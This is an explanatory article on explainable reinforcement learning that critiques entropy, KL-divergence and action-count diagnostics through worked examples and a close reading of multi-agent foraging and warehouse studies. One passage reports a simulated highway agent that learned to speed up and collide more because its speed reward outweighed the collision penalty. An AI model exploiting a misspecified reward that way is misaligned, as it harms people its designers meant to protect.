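# Explaining reinforcement learning agents, and what simple measurements of their behaviour cannot show

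## What is there to explain about a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It learns from numerical rewards rather than from examples of the right action. The rewards sometimes arrive long after the actions that earned them, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Agents of this kind have beaten professional poker players, and one ranked in the top 0.2% of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II (Bekkemoen, 2023, *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*). Most of them choose their actions with a neural network, and a person can't read the reasons for those choices from the network's many numbers.

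Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why agents act as they do. The field grew quickly after 2017, when the American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI. Bekkemoen's review covers 189 studies, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250. Researchers also often draw conclusions from measurements that take much less work, such as counting an agent's actions or plotting how much it changes during training.

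### How an agent learns

As an example, a delivery robot starts in cell 1 of a seven-cell corridor and has to bring a parcel to cell 7. At each time step it receives an observation, which consists of its current cell, the number of steps so far, and a sensor reading for the doorway at cell 4, where a cart sometimes stands. It then picks one of two actions, move forward or wait. The reward is 10 for delivering the parcel and −10 for colliding with a cart. Either event ends the episode, which is one complete run. In 4 runs out of 100, a cart blocks the doorway when the robot first gets there and leaves one step later.

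The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives after k steps is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives straight through delivers on its sixth action, and its return is 10 × 0.9^5, about 5.9. A single wait on the way lowers the return to about 5.3.

The policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In cell 3 with a cart ahead, the action value of moving forward is −10, and that of waiting is about 6.6 if the robot then drives on to the end.

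Q-learning estimates these action values and picks the action with the highest one. After each step it moves its old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the state that followed, and α the learning rate. With α = 0.5 and every estimate at zero, the first delivery raises the estimate for moving forward in cell 6 to 5. The next run raises the estimate for cell 5 to 2.25, and later runs raise the estimates for cells further back along the corridor. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the most popular of these methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also limits how far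 a single update can move the policy.

An on-policy algorithm learns only from runs that its current policy has just produced. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from older experience, which it keeps in a replay buffer and samples repeatedly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives needing less data as the advantage of reusing experience. This division is separate from the one between methods that learn values and methods that learn policies. Q-learning is off-policy and PPO is on-policy, but Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups SARSA, which is on-policy, with Q-learning among the methods that learn values, and has a section on off-policy methods that learn policies.

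An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently rates best, it might never find out about the others. According to *A Policy Resonance Approach to Solve the Problem of Responsibility Diffusion* (2022), value-based algorithms mostly explore by choosing a random action on a fraction of steps (ε-greedy). Policy-based algorithms keep the policy itself random, with a bonus in training for spreading probability over several actions. Even with exploration, the corridor robot meets a cart in only 4 runs out of 100, so it learns nothing about carts from most of its runs, whichever algorithm it uses.

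Two complications matter for the warehouse and foraging tasks discussed later. In a partially observable task, the observation leaves out part of the state, as it would if the corridor robot lost its doorway sensor. In a multi-agent task, several agents learn at once, and each has to adapt to the others' changing behaviour. Designers often train one network for a whole team of cooperating agents, which is called parameter sharing.

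### What the return leaves open

Researchers usually track training with a return curve, which plots average return against training time. The curve is a good measure of how well the agent has learned to collect the reward its designers specified.

Suppose that the learning curves of two corridor robots both level off at an average return of 5.3. The careful robot waits for one step before the doorway in every run, whether or not there is a cart, and never hits anything. The reckless one never waits and crashes in 4 runs out of 100, but its quicker deliveries almost exactly offset the crashes. The curves don't show this difference, which matters to people who work in the corridor. They also don't show that either robot could raise its average to 5.9 by waiting only when its sensor reported a cart.

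*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an actual training run in which an agent learned to drive on a simulated four-lane highway. The agent received a penalty of 1 for a collision and rewards at each step for speed (up to 0.4) and for keeping to the right (up to 0.1). In the first million time steps it learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps survival had reached 0.85. After that the agent learned to speed up, which increased its return even though it collided more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties.

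*On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) makes the same complaint about multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in this case for teams of agents. It argues that standard evaluation, which relies on returns or statistics derived from them, can hide what the agents are doing. Bekkemoen makes the more practical objection that the return indicates performance but is of little use for finding and repairing a fault. He adds that the objective an agent learns from usually omits some of the downsides of real deployment, since nobody knows how to specify them all. If he is right, averaging over more runs would not help, because the reward never included those downsides.

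### Five things one might ask about

The request to "explain this agent" doesn't specify what to explain. Someone may want to know about a single action or about everything the agent has learned, and an answer to one can be useless for the other. Rachum and colleagues pooled the categories of three earlier surveys and counted the papers in each. The table applies the main categories to the corridor robot and adds recurring behaviour, a category that Rachum and colleagues propose themselves.

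| Target | Sample question | Papers counted by Rachum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did the robot wait at step 3 of run 137? | 105 |
| One episode | Which step of run 137 led to the crash? | 11 |
| The whole policy | By what rule does the robot choose between moving and waiting? | 192 |
| A recurring behaviour | Why does the robot keep stopping at an empty doorway? | none |
| The course of learning | Why did the robot give up waiting halfway through training? | 17 |

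They also list the agent's objective ("What is the agent optimizing?"), with three papers. Other authors divide the field differently. Saulières recognises only policies, sequences and actions as targets, and places work on influential moments in training under summaries of the policy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, put the learning process in a separate category, together with the rewards and dynamics of the environment. This category is useful for finding out where an agent went wrong, because a fault that arose early in training may leave no trace in any single later action.

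A recurring behaviour can need its own explanation, separate from those of single actions and the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that chooses well among millions of songs, except that it answers 10% of all requests with *The Final Countdown*. Any one of those choices is harmless, so explaining a single action would miss the fault, and explaining the whole policy would hide it among everything the service does properly. They describe a behaviour as something that consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and belongs to certain situations, and they define it formally as a number computed from the policy. By their account, no existing method lets a user specify such a behaviour and ask why it occurs. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close, but it uses recurring patterns found in recorded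 runs to explain individual decisions, so the behaviour is part of the explanation rather than the thing being explained.

### Measuring, explaining and intervening

Bekkemoen sorts the questions people ask about an agent into six types: how it works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if circumstances changed, and how to get it to do something. A good description of the agent's behaviour is enough to answer "what did it do?", but the other five types need an account of what that behaviour depends on.

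The careful corridor robot waits on about 14% of its steps. This figure is a measurement, a number computed from actions (or action probabilities) without any model of why the agent acts, so it is correct whatever causes the waiting. Suppose an engineer watches the robot halt in front of a cart and reports that it waits because the sensor has detected the cart. That is an explanation, because it names something the waiting is supposed to depend on. It is plausible but false, since this robot also halts when the doorway is empty.

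To find out, the engineer can give the policy two observations that differ only in the sensor reading and compare the probability of waiting. For the careful robot, the probability is the same for both. A deliberate change made to test a proposed cause is called an intervention.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) tests whether an agent's policy depends on a signal it observes in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. The signal is either purple or green. The experimenters queried the policy once with the original observations and once with the signal flipped. They then computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and averaged it over 100 episodes for each cell of the maze. One agent, which had learned from how much better each action was than the policy's average, depended on the signal throughout the maze. Khlifi and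 colleagues use the same divergence only to measure how much a policy changes from one training update to the next. The maze result is evidence about causes because the experimenters flipped the signal and left everything else the same.

Researchers can intervene on the training data as well as on the agent's input. *TREX* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers removed particular runs from the training data, trained small policies on what remained, and attributed any change in behaviour to the missing runs. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual test of an explanation meant to identify critical inputs or moments. The tester removes those identified as critical and checks whether performance collapses, then removes those identified as unimportant and checks whether performance holds. Such tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what determines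 the agent's behaviour. Some authors prefer the word fidelity, and Bekkemoen finds no clear distinction between the two terms in the literature.

Milani and colleagues warn that readers may assume causation where an explanation has only established a correlation. They are also wary of plausible stories composed after the fact, which can raise trust in an agent without being based on how it decides. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Saulières counts plots of metrics as one way of explaining a policy, under the name "inspection", and Khlifi and colleagues call their own measurements tools of explainable AI. These labels matter because it is easy to go from observing that an agent rarely waits to claiming that it fails because it rarely waits.

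### Failure points and environment features

Khlifi and colleagues conclude that even simple methods can make "algorithmic failure points and environment features easier to detect". Checking this claim first requires defining both "algorithmic failure points" and "environment features".

A failure point is a state, a moment or a stage of training at which an agent or its learning algorithm goes wrong. For the reckless corridor robot, it is cell 3 with a cart ahead. For the highway driver, it is the stage after four million steps, if we give collisions more weight than the reward function does. The agent was doing what it was rewarded for, so the standard by which it failed has to come from outside the return. In the study by Khlifi and colleagues, the suspected fault is in the learning algorithms. Q-learning methods learned almost nothing in a simulated warehouse where policy-gradient methods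 did well, and the successful policies relied heavily on one action that the Q-learners had apparently not learned to exploit.

An environment feature is a property of the task that good behaviour must exploit. In the same study's foraging task, each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents can collect the food only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. A low-level agent next to high-level food gains nothing until a partner joins it. In the corridor, the feature is that a cart clears the doorway after one step, which makes waiting useful in 4 runs out of 100. Removing the wait action would reveal this, because the best average any robot could reach would fall from 5.9 to 5.3. Counting waits would not, because the careful robot waits in every run and earns no more than the reckless robot, which never waits.

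## What do entropy, divergence and action counts measure?

Khlifi and colleagues rely on three measurements. Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions for a single observation, update divergence measures how far one round of training moved the policy, and action frequency measures how often the agent took each action. All three take little computation and are easy to overinterpret.

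### Policy entropy

For a policy π and an observation o, the entropy is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid o)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,\ln \pi(a\mid o)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With six actions, the maximum is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. A policy that gives one action a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five 0.1 has an entropy of 1.50 nats, of which the most likely action contributes 0.35 and the other five together contribute 1.15. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy, which is about 4.5 for this policy.

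The maximum entropy depends on the number of actions. An entropy of 1.50 is 84% of the maximum for six actions, but the two-action corridor robot can never exceed 0.69. Comparisons between tasks with different numbers of actions should therefore use entropy divided by its maximum. In a policy-based agent, high entropy may also reflect the size of the exploration bonus used in training rather than any difficulty in the task.

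Computing entropy requires only the action probabilities for a sample of observations from training or evaluation. Policy-gradient agents output these probabilities directly, but Q-learners output action values, which need converting to probabilities. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mention two ways to do this. One gives the chosen action a probability of 100%. The other is softmax, which raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their sum.

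The two conversions can give very different entropies. Suppose the corridor robot is a Q-learner standing in cell 3 with an empty doorway ahead. Driving on is worth 7.29 and waiting 6.56, so it always drives on except when exploring. Under the 100% rule, its entropy is zero. Under softmax, the probability of driving on is only 67% and the entropy is 0.63, close to the maximum. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the robot would behave exactly as before, but its softmax entropy would fall below 0.01. An entropy figure for a Q-learner therefore means little unless the conversion method is reported with it.

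### Update divergence

Update divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy after a training update and the policy before it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

Measuring divergence requires two versions of the policy and one set of observations on which to query both. It is done during training, because the policy doesn't change during evaluation.

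Suppose an update to a six-action policy raises the probability of the most likely action from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers each of the other five from 0.1 to 0.06. The most likely action adds 0.236 to the KL divergence and the other five together subtract 0.153, so the divergence is about 0.08 nats. The update also lowers entropy from 1.50 to 1.09 nats. If the next update reverses the change, its divergence is about 0.09 nats rather than 0.08, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The two updates add up to 0.17 nats of divergence, although the policy has ended where it began. Divergence can therefore stay high for a long time while the agent learns nothing new.

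Divergence measures how much a policy changes, not how random its choices are. Lasting high divergence therefore doesn't show that a policy is stochastic, meaning that it keeps choosing at random among several actions, although Khlifi and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A policy that always picks uniformly among six actions has the maximum entropy of 1.79 nats and a divergence of zero. A deterministic policy that switches to a different action at every update has an entropy of zero and an infinite divergence, because the old policy gave the new action a probability of zero. A nearly deterministic policy shows the same pattern with finite numbers. If it puts 0.99 on one action and 0.002 on each of the others, and an update makes a different action the favourite, its entropy stays at 0.07 nats while the divergence is 6.1 nats.

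Their reading has some merit. Policy networks usually compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, so the same change in scores has less effect when one action already has a probability near 1. The change in scores that raised the favourite's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996, and the divergence would be 0.002 nats instead of 0.08. Entropy and divergence may therefore fall together as an agent settles on its choices. But this is a tendency of networks that use softmax, and researchers can find out whether a policy is stochastic by measuring its entropy directly.

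Low divergence is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have finished learning, but a small learning rate, a lack of reward to learn from, or PPO's limit on each update can also keep divergence low. Comparing the divergence of two algorithms is fair only if their updates are similar in size, because one may make many small updates in the time the other takes to make one large update.

### Action frequency and the softmax problem

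If an agent takes action a on n_a steps, the frequency of that action is

$$f(a) = \frac{n_a}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Computing it requires only a log of actions, not access to the network. For Q-learners, it matters whether the log comes from training or evaluation. A Q-learner that explores by acting at random on 30% of its training steps will take each of six actions on at least 5% of its training steps, even if the action is useless. Evaluation normally leaves this exploration out. In a companion study by the same team, *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) evaluated agents at 201 evenly spaced points during training, with 32 episodes at each. A protocol like this shows how action frequencies change over training without distortion from the exploration rate.

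Task Switching is based on action frequency, which ignores order, so it does not count how often an agent changes from one activity to another, as its name suggests. An agent that loads three times and then waits three times switches once, while an agent that alternates between loading and waiting for six steps switches five times. Both have a frequency of 50% for each action.

The formula that Khlifi and colleagues print for Task Switching has a more serious problem. It applies softmax to the raw counts:

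$$\mathrm{TS}(a) = \frac{e^{\,n_a}}{\sum_b e^{\,n_b}}$$

Softmax suits the scores of a network, which can be negative and have no meaningful total. Counts don't need softmax, because dividing each count by the total gives the action's frequency. The table shows the result of each formula for an agent that took six actions 3, 4, 4, 4, 7 and 3 times, respectively.

| Action | Count | Share of steps | Softmax of counts |
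|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 16% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 16% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 16% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 7 | 28% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 12% | 1.5% |

Under softmax, the ratio between two actions' shares depends on the difference between their counts. The fifth action was less than twice as common as the second, but its softmax share is e³, or about 20, times as large. The shares also depend on the length of the recording. If the recording were twice as long and the agent kept behaving in the same way, every count would double, and the fifth action's share would rise from 84% to 99%.

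Longer recordings make this worse. An agent with five actions and counts of 110, 100, 100, 100 and 90 took its most-used action on 22% of steps, when an even split would give 20%, yet the softmax share of that action is over 99.9%. This agent therefore seems to rely more on its most-used action than the agent in the table, which took its own on 28% of steps. Softmax keeps a single agent's actions in the right order, so it can support a claim about which action the agent used most, but not about how heavily the agent relied on that action or which of two agents relied more on theirs.

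This matters only if the study's program followed the printed formula. The program may have just divided the counts by their total, in which case the plots are right and the formula is a mistake. Or it may have divided first and then applied softmax to the shares, which causes the opposite error. The 28% in the table would fall to 19%, and an agent that took one of six actions on every step would appear to take it only 35% of the time. No public code for the study seems to exist. InstaDeep, the company where the research was done, links to none on its page about the study, and the code that Mahjoub and colleagues announce is for their own measure. The question can't be settled without the program, but plotted values would narrow it down. A value above 35% for one of six actions rules out softmax of shares, and values nearly all at 0% or 100% would point to softmax of raw counts.

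### Rare states and continuous actions

Entropy and divergence have one value per observation, and researchers usually plot the average. If the observations come from ordinary runs, this average weights each situation by how often it occurs. The corridor robot sees a cart in only about 4 of 600 observations. Suppose it is certain of its action everywhere except in front of a cart, where it is equally likely to wait or to drive into the cart. Its entropy there is 0.69 nats, but its average entropy is only about 0.005 nats, so the robot looks almost certain of its actions.

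Average divergence can hide a fault that arises in a single update. Suppose the robot waits for a cart with probability 0.99, and an update reduces this to 0.01 without changing anything else. The divergence is 4.5 nats for the observation with the cart and zero for all others, so the average is about 0.03 nats. That is less than half of the 0.08 nats from the unremarkable update described earlier, even though the robot now hits carts nearly every time instead of avoiding them. Plotting the maximum as well as the average would help if the sample contains a cart.

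Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, explain why researchers nevertheless sample observations from actual runs. Averaging over every conceivable observation would include ones the policy never met in training, where it may behave arbitrarily. They accept that the states visited can vary a great deal from run to run, and use several runs to reduce the problem. But for the corridor robot, about two in three sets of 10 runs would contain no cart.

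Action frequency also averages over observations, so it does not show which actions the agent takes in which situations. The careful robot waits only before the doorway, and waiting makes up 14% of its actions. A robot that waited at random, with probability one in seven at each step, would have the same frequency of waiting. The careful robot's entropy is zero and the random robot's is 0.41 nats, so measuring entropy as well as action frequency distinguishes the two robots here.

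Continuous actions are also hard to count. A robot that can choose any speed will hardly ever choose exactly the same speed twice, so nearly every count would be one. Useful counts require sorting the speeds into bins, and the result depends on where the bins begin and end. If a robot's speeds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second, two bins that meet at 0.5 show an even split between slow and fast, but three equal bins between 0 and 1 put every step in the middle bin.

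The entropy of continuous actions can be calculated without dividing them into bins, but it depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. A policy that draws its speed from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second has an entropy of −0.88 nats. If the speed is measured in centimetres per second, the same policy has an entropy of 3.72 nats.

KL divergence doesn't depend on the unit, but as Bettini and colleagues point out, it grows without limit as policies become more certain. Suppose an update shifts the average speed by 0.1 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The divergence is 0.005 nats if the standard deviation is 1, and 50 nats if the standard deviation is 0.01. Bettini and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.1 in both cases.

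### Differences between agents

The measurements so far describe one agent at a time. In a team, researchers also want to know whether the agents have specialised, which is harder to judge when they share parameters. Two agents that share a network have the same action probabilities whenever they have the same observation, so any systematic difference between their action frequencies must come from what they observed. Designers can include each agent's number in its observation, which lets a shared network treat agents differently. Even then, one update to the network can change every agent's policy, so the agents' divergence curves are not independent evidence.

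Bettini and colleagues compared robots that shared one network with robots that had separate networks. In one simulated task, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid link, had to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. The robots couldn't observe their own size. They never got through with a shared network, but learned to use the right gaps when each had its own. In another task, the robots were identical but the link carried an off-centre load. The shared network earned as much reward as separate ones, because it could infer from the observations which robot it was controlling. It was less robust than the separate networks when the experimenters added noise to those observations.

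In *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) propose measuring such differences using something like action frequency. They average each agent's action probabilities over a window of time steps, add the KL divergences in both directions between two agents' averages, and take the mean over all pairs. They use a window because two footballers passing a ball back and forth do different things at any given moment but have much the same role. Other versions of role diversity compare how far the agents' fields of view overlap, or how much value the learning algorithm assigns to each agent.

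The authors recommend separate networks for tasks with high action-based role diversity, but their results only partly support this. In a task with a diversity score of 17.6, separate networks gained 53.2 points of reward from a common starting level, while a shared network gained 15.9. But in two tasks with scores of 17.8 and 18.3, the shared network did slightly better. The score also depends on what counts as a different action. In one StarCraft battle, it was 19.3 when the authors kept all actions apart and 3.3 when they grouped them into types such as moving and attacking.

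The System Neural Diversity of Bettini and colleagues removes the effect of different observations by evaluating every agent's policy on the same ones. It takes the average Wasserstein distance between the policies in each pair, then averages over the pairs. If agents fully share a network and receive identical inputs, the result is zero by construction, but role diversity can still be positive because the agents have been in different situations.

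In a test with four agents, the experimenters varied how many shared a destination. All the teams reached the same reward, but their measured diversity fell as more agents shared a destination, and it approached zero when all four did. The measure also falls when extra agents duplicate existing roles. With two destinations, it dropped from 1.49 for a team of two to 0.81 for a team of eight. The experimenters acknowledge that reducing a team to one number loses a lot of information.

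Wasserstein distance works less well for discrete actions, because it depends on how the designers numbered them. Hu, Pu and colleagues give the example of three agents that always take actions 1, 4 and 5 respectively. The distance between the first two is three times the distance between the last two, even if actions 4 and 5 have nothing in common. They therefore train another network to encode each agent's action probabilities, together with the observation, in a common form, and measure distances between the encodings. This also allows comparisons between agents with different sets of actions. However, the distance now depends on how well the extra network has learned, so it is no longer a simple measurement.

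*HyperMARL* (2024) proposes an alternative that takes less computation, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each of two policies with their average. It works for discrete and continuous actions and doesn't depend on how the actions are numbered. It has a fixed maximum, which two deterministic policies reach whenever they choose different actions, no matter how similar the effects of those actions are.

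Comparing action probabilities can also miss what the actions lead to. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) argues that existing measures compare actions or visited states but ignore how far apart those states are. Two robots that cross a room by neighbouring paths may share no positions, so a measure that only counts shared positions would rate them as different as two robots that keep to opposite walls.

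None of these distances measures how much an agent contributes to its team. To estimate that, Mahjoub and colleagues copy the environment at each step, make one agent do nothing in the copy, and record how much less reward the team receives. They then average the loss over all steps. The results of this intervention correlated strongly with those of a calculation over every possible sub-team, which takes much more computation. Contributions varied more between agents with separate networks than between agents that shared one. But the test measures only the reward lost at the step where the agent does nothing. In the warehouse, where reward arrives only on delivery, making a robot idle halfway to the delivery point does not reduce the team's reward at that step, so its measured contribution there is zero.

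## What did these measurements reveal in foraging and warehouse tasks?

Khlifi and colleagues used the three measurements to investigate why one policy-gradient algorithm, MAA2C, did better than another, MAPPO, at a foraging task, and why Q-learning algorithms learned almost nothing in a simulated warehouse. In both cases they found a pattern in the agents' behaviour and proposed a cause, but did not test that cause with an experiment.

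### The two environments

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, released open-source versions of both environments. In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a square grid on which food lies at random positions. Each agent has six actions: do nothing (action 0), move north, south, west or east (actions 1 to 4), and pick up neighbouring food (action 5). A pickup succeeds only if agents with a high enough combined level attempt it at the same moment. Agent i then earns

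$$r_i = \frac{\text{level of the food} \times \text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all food levels} \times \text{sum of the levels of the agents picking it up}}$$

Suppose an agent of level 1 and an agent of level 2 pick up food of level 3, and the only other food on the grid has level 2. The first agent earns 3 × 1 / (5 × 3) = 0.2 and the second earns 0.4. Together they earn 0.6, which is this food's share of the total food level, so a team that collects everything earns 1 in total.

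In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, carry them to a goal and must put them back in an empty place before fetching another. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 square around it. It can drive under shelves when empty but must keep to the corridors when loaded. The team receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and no other reward. Each delivery triggers a request for another shelf, chosen at random. An episode lasts 500 steps, and its undiscounted return is the number of deliveries.

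Both environments have sparse rewards, meaning that agents receive nothing on most steps. Rewards are sparser in the warehouse, because a robot must find a requested shelf, load it and carry it to the goal before it receives any reward.

### Five algorithms and ten scenarios

MAA2C and MAPPO train a policy network alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of the whole team's situation. The agents need the critic only during training. MAA2C uses each batch of experience for one update. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, makes several updates with the same batch and limits how much they can change the policy.

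The other three algorithms are forms of Q-learning with a replay buffer. In IQL, each agent learns its own action values and treats the other agents as part of the environment. VDN learns a team value equal to the sum of the agents' individual values. QMIX uses another network to combine the individual values, constrained so that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's.

Khlifi and colleagues took their training setup and already tuned settings from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020). They trained the algorithms on seven foraging scenarios and three warehouse scenarios, with ten independent runs for each. Each run used a different seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training. The agents in each team shared one network.

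The table gives the highest average returns that Papoudakis and colleagues measured with this setup on their own seven foraging and three warehouse tasks, using five seeds. The foraging task name 15x15-3p-5f means a 15 × 15 grid with three agents and five pieces of food. In these names, 2s means agents see only two squares in each direction, and c means collecting any piece of food takes all the agents.

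| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | IQL | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging 8x8-2p-2f-c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Foraging 8x8-2p-2f-2s-c | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging 10x10-3p-3f | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Foraging 10x10-3p-3f-2s | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Foraging 15x15-3p-5f | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-3f | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
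| Foraging 15x15-4p-5f | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 8.38 | 21.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 32.50 | 49.42 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 10.30 | 27.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Khlifi and colleagues compared foraging returns over 70 runs per algorithm, but their foraging plots of entropy, divergence and action counts come from one seed of one scenario, 15x15-3p-5f. The three agents in that run do not make up for the missing seeds, because they share a network. Khlifi and colleagues attribute the similarity of the agents' curves to this sharing.

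### Why does MAA2C forage better than MAPPO?

Over the ten seeds, the probability that an MAA2C run would beat a MAPPO run at foraging was close to 1, so the difference in performance is well established. Khlifi and colleagues compared the two algorithms' curves to explain it. The MAA2C policies changed slowly at first and then a lot, while the agents became more certain of their actions. They read this as continued exploration that led to better strategies. They suggest that the MAPPO policy got stuck early in a local optimum for over a million steps. At a local optimum, no small change improves the policy, although a very different policy would earn more. A million steps would be about 5% of the 20 million that Papoudakis and colleagues allowed these algorithms at foraging.

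The action counts also differed, with the MAA2C agents using a broader range of actions and the MAPPO agents favouring action 4 (move east). The softmax in the printed formula may exaggerate this preference. It is still odd, because the food is placed at random, so no direction should be more useful on average. An agent that only moves east reaches the edge of the grid after at most 14 moves. Watching a few episodes would show whether the agents were pressing against the edge, which would be a more specific fault than a lack of variety.

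Khlifi and colleagues suspect MAPPO's clipping ratio. For each action in a batch, PPO computes the ratio ρ between the action's new and old probabilities, and an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

where c is the clipping ratio and "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearest end of the range. If c is 0.2 and a good action has a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.6. The update can overshoot slightly, but it has nothing to gain from going further.

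This limit, which MAA2C does not have, could plausibly slow learning. A good action with a probability of 0.01 would rise only to about 0.012 after one batch. Even if every batch raised it by the full 20%, it would take 22 batches to reach 0.5. With a clipping ratio of 0.1, each batch could raise it by only 10%, and it would take 42.

Clipping lowers update divergence by design. In a six-action policy, raising the most likely action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 at the expense of the others gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, while raising it to 0.7 gives 0.08 nats. A lower divergence for MAPPO than for MAA2C would therefore show that clipping was working, not that it was doing harm. In the warehouse, MAPPO made between 1.5 and 2.6 times as many deliveries as MAA2C, and Papoudakis and colleagues credit the clipped objective for this.

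The hypothesis is also vague enough to fit very different curves. According to Khlifi and colleagues, too small a ratio makes PPO overcautious and too large a ratio can destabilise it. They describe MAPPO's problem as premature convergence in one place and slow convergence in another. Both would produce low divergence, but entropy could distinguish them, since it is low in a policy that has settled too early and high in one that is still learning slowly.

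Papoudakis and colleagues' results support part of the diagnosis. The team also tested versions of both algorithms in which each agent has its own critic and learns without information about the others. On 15x15-3p-5f, the A2C version scored 0.89 and the PPO version 0.77, almost the same gap as between MAA2C and MAPPO. Some difference between PPO and A2C in these experiments therefore probably causes the gap, not the shared critic.

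Clipping is only one possible explanation for a difference between the entropy curves of PPO and A2C. PPO also makes repeated updates with each batch, which A2C does not. In addition, Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately. Their search covered the learning rate, networks with and without memory, and an exploration bonus of either 0.01 or 0.001, but not the clipping ratio. A tenfold difference in exploration bonus could by itself produce different entropy curves.

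What the measurements can reveal also depends on the scenario. MAPPO's return fell from 0.99 to 0.72 on the 10 × 10 grid when the agents could see only two squares in each direction, while MAA2C's fell only from 1.00 to 0.96. The pattern was the same on the smaller grid. Clipping works the same way however far the agents can see, so clipping alone does not explain why limited sight hurts MAPPO so much more. In 15x15-3p-5f the agents see the whole grid, so measurements from that scenario could not have revealed this weakness.

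The hypothesis would be easy to test by having MAPPO make only one update with each batch. The new and old policies would then be identical when MAPPO computes their ratio, ρ, so ρ would be 1 and clipping would have no effect. With all other settings equal, MAPPO would be almost the same algorithm as MAA2C. If the gap in returns remained, clipping would not be the cause. If the gap closed, the experimenters could restore the repeated updates and try several clipping ratios, with ten seeds for each. Khlifi and colleagues would be right if some other ratio brought MAPPO close to MAA2C.

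### Why do Q-learners fail in the warehouse?

None of the three Q-learning algorithms averaged even one delivery per episode in any of the warehouses. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards and conclude that value decomposition needs sufficiently dense ones. VDN and QMIX have to estimate each agent's contribution from the value of the whole team, which is difficult when the team's reward is nearly always zero.

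Christianos and colleagues had already found a similar failure. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, QMIX made no deliveries, while independent actor-critic agents, which each learn their own policy and critic, made 40. These agents had been rewarded individually, whereas QMIX requires a reward shared by the whole team. The experimenters therefore also trained the actor-critic agents with a shared reward in the easiest warehouse, and the agents still learned. Sparse reward may prevent particular algorithms from learning, but clearly not all of them.

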